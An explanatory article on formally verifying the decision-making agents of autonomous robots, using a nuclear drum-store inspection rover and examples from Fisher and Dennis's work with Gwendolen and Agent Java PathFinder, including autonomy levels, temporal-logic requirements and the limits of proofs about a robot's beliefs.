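# Verification of autonomous robots and the human factors of delegating dangerous tasks to them

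## Autonomy, delegation and the meaning of verification

An autonomous robot is one whose software chooses some of its actions without a human deciding each one. Engineers build such robots for nuclear stores, disaster sites, mines and other places that can injure or kill people. Two fields of research help assess whether using them there is safe. Verification research develops methods for showing that a system meets its written specification. Much of the work on verifying robots' decisions comes from computer scientists Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis and their colleagues at the universities of Liverpool and Manchester. Human factors research studies the people who work with the robot, especially the operator, who directs it, monitors it or can stop it while it works.

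Anyone who wants to put such a robot to work has to establish whether its decisions are right, who must accept the evidence that they are, and whether the operator can step in when something goes wrong. In regulated industries, acceptance usually means certification, an independent body's determination that the system complies with the applicable rules. To step in, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

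### A robot in a waste store

All three questions come up in the inspection of stored radioactive waste. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of steel drums containing low-level waste. At each waypoint, a fixed point on its map, the rover takes a radiation reading, which helps to show whether the drums are still sound. It keeps a set distance from the drums, avoids areas of high radiation if it can, and reports its measurements. An operator directs it and watches from outside.

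*Simulating Ionising Radiation in Gazebo for Robotic Nuclear Inspection Challenges* (Wright, West and colleagues, 2021) adapts its inspection task from a real drum store at Culham, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's fusion research site near Oxford. The modelled store covers about 12 by 36 metres, with 200-litre drums on pallets stacked up to three high. Drums can bulge as gas builds up inside them, corrode, or be damaged in accidental drops, so someone has to check each one at intervals, record its condition against its tag and measure its dose rate. In 2021 staff still did this by hand.

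Robots for this kind of work exist. Griffiths, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *CARMA Nuclear Inspection Robot*, presented a semi-autonomous radiation monitor on a commercial Turtlebot 2 base, cheap enough to replace. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, programmed a four-wheel-drive Scout Mini for a nuclear inspection task and tested it in a simulated waste store and in the laboratory. The potential demand is large. *Safe-ROS* cites a British plan to decommission 17 old nuclear sites, including Sellafield, which accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste.

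### Reasons for handing over control

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives four reasons for using autonomy. The place may be too remote for direct human control or too hostile for people to be nearby. The work may be too long or repetitive for people to do well, or the system may have to react faster than a human can. The paper adds that autonomy may be cheaper, since people need training, safe surroundings, medical support and legal oversight.

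The drum store is hostile and the work is repetitive, so two of the reasons apply. Hostility alone would justify only remote control, which already keeps the operator away from the radiation. The case for autonomy depends on how well remote control works, and Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* that it often works badly. The operator relies on cameras and sensors to perceive the surroundings, commands may arrive late, and nobody can walk over to correct a mistake. One of their examples is the JET fusion reactor, also at Culham, where five operators controlled a single two-armed manipulator. In their view, moving people out of danger initially raises safety but lowers efficiency, which can recover only once the machine takes over more of the work. They concede that the evidence for this pattern is often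 anecdotal.

### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

Under remote control, the operator makes every decision, and the robot only has to deliver good images and carry out commands accurately. Under supervised autonomy, the operator makes the important decisions and leaves the details to the software. For example, the operator marks a row of drums, and the robot finds its own way there. Under full autonomy, the software makes the important decisions as well.

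The communication link is a weak point in supervision. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues warn that an unmanned aircraft that loses contact could become an "uncontrolled missile" unless it carries its own fallback system. Losing contact is less of a problem for a wheeled robot, since it can usually just stop.

Engineers often want finer distinctions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses seven levels, roughly following the scale that the engineering body SAE International drew up for road vehicles. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the drum store.

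| Level | What the operator has to do | In the drum store |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | The operator drives the robot by joystick |
| Low | Nothing, for straightforward tasks | The robot returns to its charger with nobody watching |
| Assistance | Stay partly in control, or be ready to take control back at any time | The operator steers and the software brakes near a drum |
| Partial | Monitor constantly and be ready to intervene at once | The robot drives the patrol and the operator watches the video |
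| Conditional | Respond when the system asks | The robot patrols and calls the operator if something blocks its route |
| High | Nothing, within set circumstances | The robot patrols alone as long as the layout matches its map |
| Full | Nothing | The robot also deals with leaks, strangers and blocked routes |

The levels do not quite form a single scale, because how much a robot can do is a different matter from how little help it needs. At the low level nobody stands ready to take over, because the robot does only simple tasks, whereas at partial autonomy, two levels higher, the operator must watch all the time.

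Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues therefore separate the level of autonomy, which is how little human involvement a task needs, from its scope, which is how many kinds of task the robot can do on its own. They compare two robot vacuum cleaners. Both can cross a room and avoid the furniture, but one also schedules its cleaning around the household, so it has the greater scope. Widening the scope often lowers the level, because a designer who adds tasks tends to add some that the robot cannot manage alone. A drum-store robot that only patrols and measures might need no help for weeks. If it must also deal with leaks and intruders, its scope grows, but its level on those new tasks may drop to calling the operator. A regulator therefore learns very little from a claim that a robot is "highly autonomous" unless the claim specifies which tasks it covers.

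### What a person hands over

The same paper describes the history of tools as a history of delegation. A person using a hammer controls it, understands why it works and knows the rules for using it, such as not hitting other people. The person can also judge when to break that rule, for instance to defend a family in danger.

As machines grew more complicated, people first handed over the details of operating them. Few drivers could describe what happens between the brake pedal and the wheels, but drivers still decide to stop at a red light. A self-driving car also takes over following the rules, so the car must stop at the light. A person still judges exceptional cases, and responsibility returns to the human when the car fails in a dangerous situation or meets a dilemma. The last step is to hand over that judgement too, and the software then replaces the person completely.

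In the drum store, the early steps look harmless. The robot controls its own wheels, and then also its distance from the drums. The last step is much harder, as an example from Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues shows. A robot inspecting barrels of nuclear waste detects liquid creeping towards it from what may be a leaking barrel. Its sensors may not be able to tell a harmful spill from water, and it has to decide whether to analyse the liquid or get out of the way and carry on. If it meets a person, it has to work out whether that is a colleague or an intruder, and whom to tell. The only way out of the liquid's path might also run closer to a drum than the rules allow. A competent inspector would decide what to do in a second or two, but nobody would have written the answer down beforehand.

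Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not let a driver break the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, on the grounds that one may not endanger one person to save another. Other legal systems might well allow it. Whoever programs the robot has to decide whether it may break the limit in such an emergency, and express that decision in a form that somebody else can check.

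### Specification, verification, validation and testing

A specification is the written statement of what a system must and must not do. It is hard to write because regulators have always left a good deal to the common sense of trained people. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues give the example that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings. A pilot would notice a missing wing without such a rule, but software will detect it only if someone has thought to include the check.

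A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. An air traffic control program could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft, and a drum-store robot that never leaves its charger will never go too close to a drum. The distance rule therefore needs a second requirement alongside it, such as "visit every waypoint during the shift".

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification, while validation means showing that it does what is needed in its real setting. Testing runs the robot, or a simulation of it, through chosen cases and can supply evidence for either, but only about those cases. Model checking automatically searches all of a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property, so it misses no cases within what it searches. However, it often searches a simplified model of the system, and someone must then compare the results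 with reality.

Benjumea and colleagues keep these activities separate. They began with the requirement that the robot stay a safe distance from obstacles, and made it precise enough for a program to follow by requiring the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified both the small program that applies this rule and its connection to the rest of the robot, then validated the whole system in simulation and laboratory tests.

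A robot could pass the verification and still fail the validation. The rule applies only when the robot detects an obstacle. If the laser scanner misses the edge of a pallet, the robot drives into it while the program behaves exactly as specified. The 5 centimetres might also be wrong. Wright, West and colleagues limited a robot to half a metre per second in one of their simulations. At that speed, it covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and the sensor reading, the decision and the braking would all have to fit into that time. A proof that the program always orders a stop does not show that the robot will stop in time, because that also depends on the sensor, the brakes and the floor.

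A robot may complete a hundred patrols without trouble and still contain a fault, because none of the patrols included the pair of events that triggers it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster found a fault that depended on timing in the program controlling a satellite. If a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, the program could try to go to two places at once. They discovered this when an attempted proof failed. In the store, the equivalent would be a new order from the operator arriving while the robot is backing away from an obstacle.

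Success in simulation does not guarantee success in the store. The simulator built by Wright, West and colleagues reproduces how gamma radiation weakens with distance and behind walls, but it leaves out scattering and reflection so that it can run quickly on ordinary computers. In a real building, these effects can make a wall or bench close to a strong source look like a weak source itself. A robot that maps the simulated store perfectly might report contamination on a clean wall in the real store, or refuse to approach a waypoint because of that false reading.

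Testing robots at the nuclear sites where they will work is difficult because access is restricted. In laboratories, the duty to keep people's exposure as low as reasonably practicable limits the strength of the radiation sources that can be used. Developers can use a mock-up without radiation, but then they can't test how radiation might affect the cameras and laser scanners. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues also point out that physical tests never repeat exactly, because the robot wears and its surroundings change. Developers therefore combine several imperfect kinds of evidence.

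### The layers of a robot

The kind of evidence that suits each part of a robot depends on how the robot is built. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a structure with three layers that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as wheels, motors, a laser scanner and a radiation detector. The middle layer is continuous control, which moves the robot to a destination by making small adjustments to speed and direction. The top layer is a decision-making program that picks the destination and acts again only when something unexpected happens or a new choice is needed. They propose real-world testing for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for continuous control, and formal verification, meaning proof by mathematical and logical methods, for the decisions.

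The software that connects these parts is very often the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is middleware, a layer that lets separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Nodes publish messages on named channels called topics, subscribe to the topics they need, and use services for direct requests. In the Scout Mini project, one node turns the laser scanner's three-dimensional data into a flat scan, another uses the scan to estimate the robot's position on a map, and a third plans a path and sends speed commands. Benjumea and colleagues cite 2024 figures of more than 3,000 ROS packages and over 1,250 companies using them.

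The popularity of ROS both helps and hinders verification. Separate nodes let engineers check each part with a method that suits it. But many shared packages have never been formally verified, and Benjumea and colleagues' proofs don't cover the core of ROS, including the passing of messages between nodes. If ROS drops a message telling the robot to stop, their proof about the program that sent it still holds, but the robot might not stop.

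The top layer is a better target for verification because so little information reaches it. Its decision-making program is often a rational agent, meaning one with explicit reasons for its choices, and it rarely works from exact sensor values. Instead, the layers below pass it percepts, such as "too close", which are typically either present or absent. A robot in a room has a practically endless range of possible positions and speeds, but ten such percepts allow only 1,024 combinations at any one moment, which a computer can check one by one.

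## Model checking the program that makes a robot's decisions

A program that chooses a robot's next task can respond correctly to each combination of percepts on its own and still go wrong when one combination follows another. The check must therefore cover sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast. Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues deal with this by moving the robot's important choices into a small rational agent and running only that agent through the percepts it might receive.

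### Why the choices go into a separate program

Engineers have traditionally described machines that both move and decide as hybrid automata, which are sets of states with jumps between them and equations inside each state for how quantities such as speed and position change. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, find this a poor fit for complicated decisions. The speeds and positions possible in one state depend on those in the state before, so a tool often has to analyse the whole automaton at once, and engineers can reuse little of the work after a change. A single step of logical reasoning may become a chain of several states. The automaton also describes the software and its surroundings together, which makes it unsuitable as the program that runs on the robot. Proofs about the automaton therefore apply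 to a model of the software, but a certifier is likely to want evidence about the software itself.

Separating the agent that makes the decisions from the robot's control software avoids much of this. In the drum store, the control software drives the robot between waypoints, and the agent has only a limited set of choices, such as which waypoint to visit next and whether to give up on one that the robot can't reach.

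The split also makes the robot's behaviour easier to explain. With ordinary software, engineers care about what it does and when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that with autonomous software they often also need to know why. A rational agent picks a waypoint because of specific stored information and a specific goal, which investigators could examine after a near miss, whereas a neural network's reasons for its choice are hard to extract.

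### Beliefs, goals and plans in Gwendolen

Most rational agents follow the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) design. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms refer to data structures, so "the robot believes it is too close" means that the agent's store of beliefs contains the entry "too close".

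Dennis and her colleagues program their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed with verification in mind. A Gwendolen programmer mainly supplies initial beliefs and plans. Three plans for the inspection robot, written here for illustration, could look like this:

```
+!inspected(W) : { ~B too_close, ~B at(W) } <- move_to(W);
+!inspected(W) : { ~B too_close, B at(W) }  <- take_reading(W), +inspected(W);
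+!inspected(W) : { B too_close }            <- back_away;
```

Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger, before the colon, is the goal of having inspected waypoint W. The guard, in curly brackets, lists the conditions for using the plan, with B for "believes" and ~ for "not". The body, after the arrow, lists the deeds to carry out. The control software performs `move_to`, `take_reading` and `back_away`, while `+inspected(W)` adds a belief to the agent's store. The agent keeps trying the plans for a goal of this kind until it holds the matching belief. The robot therefore drives to the waypoint, takes a reading there, and backs away if something is too close.

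The agent repeats a reasoning cycle in which it adds new beliefs from perception, processes any messages, selects an intention and a plan for it, and carries out deeds from that plan. New beliefs, messages and goals are all events that can trigger a plan. The agent stores each intention as a stack of deeds still to be done, together with the event that started it, so the agent can have several tasks in progress.

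The condition `~B too_close` holds whenever the belief is missing, whatever the reason, so a laser scanner that has stopped working has the same effect on these plans as a clear path. To tell the two apart, the programmer has to provide another percept, such as "scanner failed", and write plans that use it.

### From AgentSpeak to Agent Java PathFinder

Gwendolen descends from AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996. An AgentSpeak program can accumulate beliefs and goals without limit, but model checkers generally need a finite number of states. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version of the language and wrote software that translated it for two existing model checkers, Spin and Java PathFinder (JPF). For Spin, which works on models written in its own language, Promela, the user had to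 set maximum numbers of beliefs, pending events, intentions and messages. JPF, which works directly on compiled Java programs, needed few of these limits.

The researchers tried both tools on a pair of simulated cleaning robots. One robot searched a grid of 25 squares for garbage and carried it to the other, which burned it in an incinerator. The first robot's arm could fail to pick up a piece, but never more than twice in a row. Five of the researchers' six requirements held. The sixth failed, though it had seemed obvious. It required that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. The second robot could burn the last piece while the first, still beside it, continued to believe the garbage was there. The robots had done nothing wrong, so the researchers had to reconsider the requirement.

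Spin was much faster than JPF. For one of the requirements, Spin took about 66 seconds and JPF took 18 hours and 49 minutes, although JPF went through fewer states. With the garbage in fixed places, Spin took about 5 seconds and JPF about 77. Bordini and colleagues noted that they had used an old version of JPF and had begun to adapt the tool to agent programs. Early experiments suggested that this would make it at least ten times as fast.

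Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a version of JPF adapted in this way. It comes with a toolkit for building BDI language interpreters in Java. The interpreters all use the same data structures for beliefs, goals and intentions, so AJPF can look these up while an agent runs. AJPF replaced the earlier approach in the group's work. In the journal version of their paper, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody still maintained the AgentSpeak tools.

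AJPF checks the actual agent program, so nobody has to show that a translated model matches it. But it is still slow, because a Gwendolen program runs on an interpreter, which runs on JPF's special Java virtual machine, which in turn runs on an ordinary one. In their lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis say that AJPF checks typically take minutes or hours, compared with seconds for tools such as Spin that check a model.

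### Writing a requirement in logic

AJPF can only check requirements written as formulas. The formulas combine temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this is always true" or "this eventually happens", with operators that refer to the agent's data. The table follows Dennis and colleagues' definitions.

| Symbol | Reading | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| □p | Always p | p is true in this state and every later one |
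| ◇p | Eventually p | p is true in this state or some later one |
| B p | The agent believes p | p follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G p | The agent has the goal p | p is in the agent's set of goals |
| I p | The agent intends p | p is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan that can achieve p |
| A p | The agent does p | p was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |

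The usual logical signs join these together: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". A requirement that the inspection robot must react when it is too close could read:

□(B too_close → ◇A back_away)

In words, whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually backs away. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that backed away an hour later would still satisfy the formula.

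An agent can satisfy a requirement written with G by holding a goal, even if it has no usable plan for it. Using I instead requires the agent to have also picked a way to pursue the goal.

### How the check works, step by step

The developers first work out which percepts the agent could receive. In the satellite system that Dennis and colleagues checked, a separate component turned sensor data into percepts, so they could get the list from its code. They then replaced the sensors and the control software with a simple environment that supplied these percepts at random. For the inspection robot, each new set of percepts would include "too close", "at waypoint W", both or neither.

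AJPF then negates the requirement and builds an automaton that recognises any program run that breaks the requirement. Fisher and Dennis explain this with a small program that picks a number from 1 to 4 and moves it one step at a time until it reaches 2. The requirement is that the number is eventually 2, so the tool searches for a run in which it never is. All four possible runs reach 2, so the requirement holds.

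The agent program itself runs on JPF's modified virtual machine. When the program reaches a random choice, the virtual machine records the choice, follows one branch, and later goes back to follow the other. The percepts are random only in that the program can't predict them, since the search tries every option. Meanwhile, a component called a listener follows each run and updates the automaton.

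The search ends when no branches remain or when a run matches the automaton. If a run matches, AJPF returns it as a counterexample, which shows the developer the sequence of events that led to the violation. If the requirement contains "eventually", AJPF also has to recognise loops, because a run can violate such a requirement by looping forever without the required event happening.

The three plans for the inspection robot contain a fault that this kind of search would expose. Suppose the robot is at its last waypoint with nothing near it. The agent selects the second plan and takes a reading. While it does so, a forklift sets down a pallet beside the robot, and the next percepts include "too close". The only deed left in the current plan is to record the waypoint as inspected. Doing this achieves the goal, so the agent drops the goal. The plan for backing away belongs to the same goal,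 so it never runs, and the robot stays where it is even though the agent believes it is too close.

A test patrol would reveal this only if somebody moved a pallet during the last reading. One repair is to add a plan that the belief itself triggers, whatever goals the agent has at the time:

```
+too_close : { B too_close } <- back_away;
```

The developer would then run the whole check again, because a new plan can interfere with the old ones.

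Dennis and colleagues found comparable gaps in their satellite program. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on physical model satellites, which they could push off course by hand. Model checking still revealed cases that the plans did not cover. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired reported a fault again. The team added plans for both. This is good evidence that the method finds faults that competent testing misses, although it comes from the method's own developers.

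### The search-and-rescue robot

The simplest published example is a robot that looks for a survivor in a collapsed building. Dennis and colleagues represented the building as a grid of three by three squares, and the robot detects a person only when both are in the same square. It has the goal of being able to leave. Its plans send it to squares it has not yet checked until it finds someone or has marked every square as empty. The main requirement is:

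□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must also believe either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The only percept that matters is whether the robot sees a person, so the environment either supplies that percept or withholds it. For a given order of squares, and ignoring repeated readings in the same square, there are ten possible outcomes, because the robot either sees someone in one of the nine squares or never sees anyone. AJPF confirmed that the requirement holds on every branch.

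A robot that never decides to leave would satisfy this formula too. Dennis and colleagues therefore also checked that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. AJPF's language cannot express "every square" directly, so they had to list all nine. A 12-by-36-metre drum store divided into one-metre squares would need 432 entries, which is one reason to describe the store by a few waypoints instead.

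Both requirements concern what the robot believes. A person under rubble may escape its sensors, and the proof would still stand.

### Three Rules of the Air

Search-and-rescue robots have no equivalent of the rulebook that pilots follow. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe checking an unmanned aircraft's agent against three of the British Rules of the Air. According to Fisher and Dennis, the agent had 36 plans and could taxi, take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land. Simulated components supplied its information about other traffic, its flight path and air traffic control.

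The first rule requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. The formula is:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

Whenever the agent believes that something is approaching head-on, it must believe that its own direction is to the right. This translation changes the rule slightly. The formula omits the danger of collision, so the sensor system has to assess that danger before it raises the alert. The formula also has no "eventually", so both beliefs must hold in the same state.

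Under the second rule, an aircraft near an aerodrome makes all its turns to the left unless it has been told otherwise:

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right))

If the agent believes that it is turning as part of its navigation and that it is near an aerodrome, and does not believe that it has other instructions, it must not believe that its direction is to the right. The formula rules out right turns, which is slightly weaker than requiring left turns.

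The third rule forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission:

□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it must believe that it has clearance.

AJPF verified all three. Writing them out also reveals a conflict between the first two. If an aircraft is making a navigation turn near an aerodrome, has no special instructions, and meets another aircraft head-on, the first formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, and the second rules that belief out. Both formulas can hold throughout a program only if the agent never holds all the beliefs that produce this conflict at the same time. It could, for example, stop believing that it is navigating once it starts to avoid a collision. A human pilot would probably avoid the collision first without noticing any contradiction, but a programmer has to set the priority explicitly, which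 lets the aviation authority see what the programmer chose.

Fisher and Dennis suggest a similar treatment for emergencies in which every option breaks some rule. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is bound to crash but can choose where. The designers rank the harms, with people above animals and animals above property. They can then verify that the agent chooses a harmful action only if every other available action would cause harm at least as serious. The same kind of requirement would suit the drum-store robot when its only way out of a spreading liquid runs too close to a drum. Verification would check that the agent consistently applies the ranking people have chosen.

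### How the cost grows

With five yes/no percepts, the agent can receive 2⁵ = 32 different inputs in each reasoning cycle. Over four cycles there are 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of inputs. With ten percepts, four cycles allow about 1.1 trillion sequences.

Many sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and intentions. If the automaton is also in the same state, the tool can merge these sequences and explore what follows only once. How much work this saves depends on the program, since an agent that remembers a lot about its past reaches fewer identical states.

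The satellite checks give a better idea of how much computation model checking requires. Dennis and colleagues ran them on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. Every requirement in the table concerns what the agent eventually believes, and most also assume that commands succeed or that the other satellites respond. The second column counts the percepts or messages that the environment could supply or withhold.

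| What they checked | Yes/no inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches its position, with no faults | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite reaches its position despite a repairable fault in one thruster | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A satellite reaches its position or registers a broken thruster, with three that can fail | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A lead agent gets four satellites into a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
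| A lead agent moves four satellites from a square into a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The single-satellite check had about 500 times as many states and took about 470 times as long once faults in all three thrusters became possible. The time doesn't depend only on the number of states, though. The last check in the table had a fifth as many states as the largest and took nearly as long. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much more logical reasoning to generate than others.

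Long requirements also make model checking slower. The team wanted to show that a satellite recovers from repairable faults, but the conditions for all three thrusters produced an automaton too large to build in a reasonable time, so they instead checked a case in which only one thruster could break.

They also kept the numbers down by assuming that percepts changed only when the agent took an action, on the view that reasoning is instantaneous and only actions take time. This is plausible for a satellite and probably for a slow wheeled robot, but it leaves out percepts that arrive while the agent is still reasoning. Someone reviewing such a proof for the drum store should ask which percepts the environment could supply and when they could change, since the result holds only for those percepts and timings.

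The environment also supplies combinations of inputs that should never occur, such as a driver braking and accelerating at the same time. A requirement may then fail only because of an impossible input, and the developer has to rule that input out or write a plan for it. Dennis and colleagues note that such inputs may not really be impossible, since a faulty sensor could produce them.

Computers are faster now than in 2013, but speed alone doesn't help much, because each extra yes/no percept doubles the number of possible inputs per cycle and so multiplies the number of four-cycle sequences by 16. If few of those sequences merged, a computer 16 times as fast could handle only one more percept in the same time.

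### Fisher's answer on scale

In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), Luke Muehlhauser asked whether rational agents would stay transparent as they grew, and whether a logical system with 100,000 rules would be clearer than a probabilistic network with 100,000 nodes. Fisher replied that the rules remain fairly readable as their number increases, but that the methods of proof do not scale so well. Verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible, so he wants to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped that a logical language could reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

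Part of his solution is to leave planning to other modules. In the drum store, a route planner could propose three ways round a blocked aisle, and the agent would only choose between them. The agent needs few rules to make that choice, and the rules can refer to simple percepts such as "route passes a high-radiation area".

This is sensible engineering, but someone still has to establish that the planner labels its routes correctly, and AJPF doesn't help with that. Fisher's figure of 100 to 1,000 rules was a hope rather than a result. The aircraft agent, which its developers called relatively straightforward, had 36 plans. A few dozen plans may well be enough for a robot that patrols, measures and calls for help. A robot that also handles leaks, intruders and damaged drums would need more plans and more percepts, and the number of percepts would probably become a problem before the number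 of plans.

### Can decisions always be separated from control?

The method requires a robot with a separate program for its decisions. Dennis and colleagues applied it successfully to adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only when a distance condition holds. The condition depends on the cars' positions, speeds, braking power and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that received the result of checking this condition as a single percept, "safe". They then used AJPF to verify that the agent accelerated only when it believed the car was safe.

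In a more complicated version, the agent also had to follow British rules on overtaking and could change lanes. AJPF verified that the agent changed lanes only when it believed doing so was safe. The team could reuse the analysis of the cars' motion and only had to show that the extra goals and rules never led the agent to override the safety condition.

The division is clear here because the agent needs only one yes/no percept about distance. Other decisions are harder to divide. Whether the drum-store robot should squeeze between two pallets depends on its speed, its turning circle and how accurately it can measure its position. Engineers can reduce these factors to a percept such as "gap passable", but then most of the decision happens in the calculation that produces the percept.

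A robot driven by one learned network poses a more basic problem. Suppose a neural network turns the drum-store robot's camera images directly into wheel speeds. It may drive very well and in some sense take account of how close the drums are, but it has no store of beliefs for the operator B to refer to and no list of plans and guards for AJPF to run. Engineers therefore can't apply this method to the network itself, though they can still test it or put a separate program around it that can stop the robot.

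It is hard to establish how common each design is. *Verifying autonomous systems* described layered designs as increasingly common in 2013, but said that designs without explicit symbols or rules remained prevalent in some areas, including robotics. When Muehlhauser asked whether there were about 20 real applications of the layered design or about 200, Fisher couldn't give a number. Companies' internal designs are hard to find out about, and his evidence was anecdotal. His conversations with engineers in universities and in the aerospace and car industries suggested that separate decision modules were spreading. He was unsure whether this was true of robots, but he saw a trend towards adding a "monitor" or "governor" that assesses actions before the robot takes them.

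Robots developed since then differ in whether they separate decisions from control. Benjumea and colleagues' 2025 inspection robot has a small program for its stopping rule, separate from its navigation software. ROS's popularity also shows that many developers build robots from separate parts, though a robot can have dozens of ROS nodes without a rational agent among them. But research on robots controlled by learned models has grown quickly. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a single model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movement commands for a robot arm. The company's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, uses one model to plan the steps and another to move the robot. This separates decisions from control again, but the planning model is itself a large neural network, so AJPF still has no agent program to check.

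None of this gives a reliable share for either design in 2025 or 2026. The share matters less for a nuclear store, because the buyer can ask for a separate decision program before the robot is built. If the robot already exists and a single network drives it, the buyer would have to add such a program.

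## What a proof about a robot's beliefs guarantees

Suppose the drum-store robot does have a separate decision program, and AJPF has verified that the program never sends the robot forward while it believes something is too close. The robot can still hit a drum, because its beliefs may be wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit. They set out to show that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will lead to something bad, which is different from showing that nothing bad will happen. Their formula is:

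B(φ → ◊bad) → ¬Iφ

The symbol φ (phi) stands for anything the agent might try to achieve. The formula means that if the agent believes achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. In the store, φ might be inspecting a waypoint behind a leaking drum, and the bad outcome might be the robot's wheels spreading contamination.

AJPF can't check this formula as it stands, because its belief operator applies to simple facts such as "too close", not to statements that one thing will lead to another. The formula is a pattern for more specific requirements, such as the rule that the cruise control agent accelerates only when it believes "safe". This agent doesn't predict anything itself, so the proof is useful only to the extent that the percept the agent receives is accurate.

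### Why prove choices rather than outcomes?

The argument in *Verifying autonomous systems* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has a complete model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will cause.
2. We regard people as acting safely if they consider the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see.
3. A rational agent's beliefs and intentions are open to inspection, so a model checker can establish whether the agent meets that standard.
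4. Verification should therefore deal with the agent's choices.

Dennis and colleagues point out that a detailed model of the world contains many assumptions deep in its code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. Running the agent through every combination of percepts avoids most of this problem.

However, the lack of a complete model is not enough to support the argument, because it rules out only unconditional guarantees about the world. Engineers often prove useful things from incomplete models, as long as they state where the model applies. The cruise control agent itself depended on such a proof about how cars move.

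The comparison with people is also incomplete, since we judge people by what they should have known as well as by what they knew. A worker who walks into a radioactive store with a dead dosimeter hasn't knowingly chosen danger, but she should have checked it. Developers can put part of this duty into the specification, for instance by requiring that the robot never enters the store unless it believes it has tested its scanner:

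□(A enter_store → B scanner_tested)

AJPF could check this like any other requirement, but no requirement of this kind will cover a hazard that nobody listed.

An agent's beliefs and intentions can be inspected, which is an advantage over human operators, whose good intentions a safety analysis usually has to assume. But inspection shows only what the agent's own vocabulary can express. Someone who inspects the cruise control agent can see that it believed "safe", but has to look elsewhere to find out why.

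### Accidental and deliberate harm

Fisher, Dennis and Webster think it matters, particularly to the public, whether a robot causes danger deliberately or by accident. They write that few safeguards can protect us if a robot is "vindictive". Their method can distinguish an agent that acted despite knowing about a danger from an "innocent" one whose beliefs were inaccurate.

In a Gwendolen program, "deliberately" means only that the warning was among the agent's beliefs when it selected its plan. This requires no malice, since a programmer can cause it by leaving one condition out of a guard.

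An obvious objection is that a worker is injured whether the robot runs them over by choice or by accident. Someone who wants fewer injuries has no reason to treat the accidental ones as less important. Accidental injuries aren't necessarily rarer, either. A faulty plan leads to the same choice whenever the same beliefs recur, but a laser scanner that can't detect clear plastic wrapping will also miss every pallet wrapped in it.

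The distinction is more useful for deciding what to repair. If the agent believed "too close" and drove on, the developers need to change its plans. If it had no such belief, they should look at the scanner or the software that turns its readings into percepts.

### Beliefs that never form

An agent that never believes anything is unsafe satisfies the formula trivially, because the "if" part is never true. The same goes for a requirement that the drum-store robot must not drive forward when it believes it is too close:

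□(B too_close → ¬A move_to)

A mistake in the program could prevent the agent from ever believing it is too close. For example, the scanner software might send a percept called `too_close` while the agent's plans refer to `tooclose`. Developers can check for this by using AJPF to try to prove that the agent never believes it is too close, □¬B too_close. This proof should fail, with a counterexample showing a run in which the belief forms. If it succeeds, they have learned nothing from proving the original requirement.

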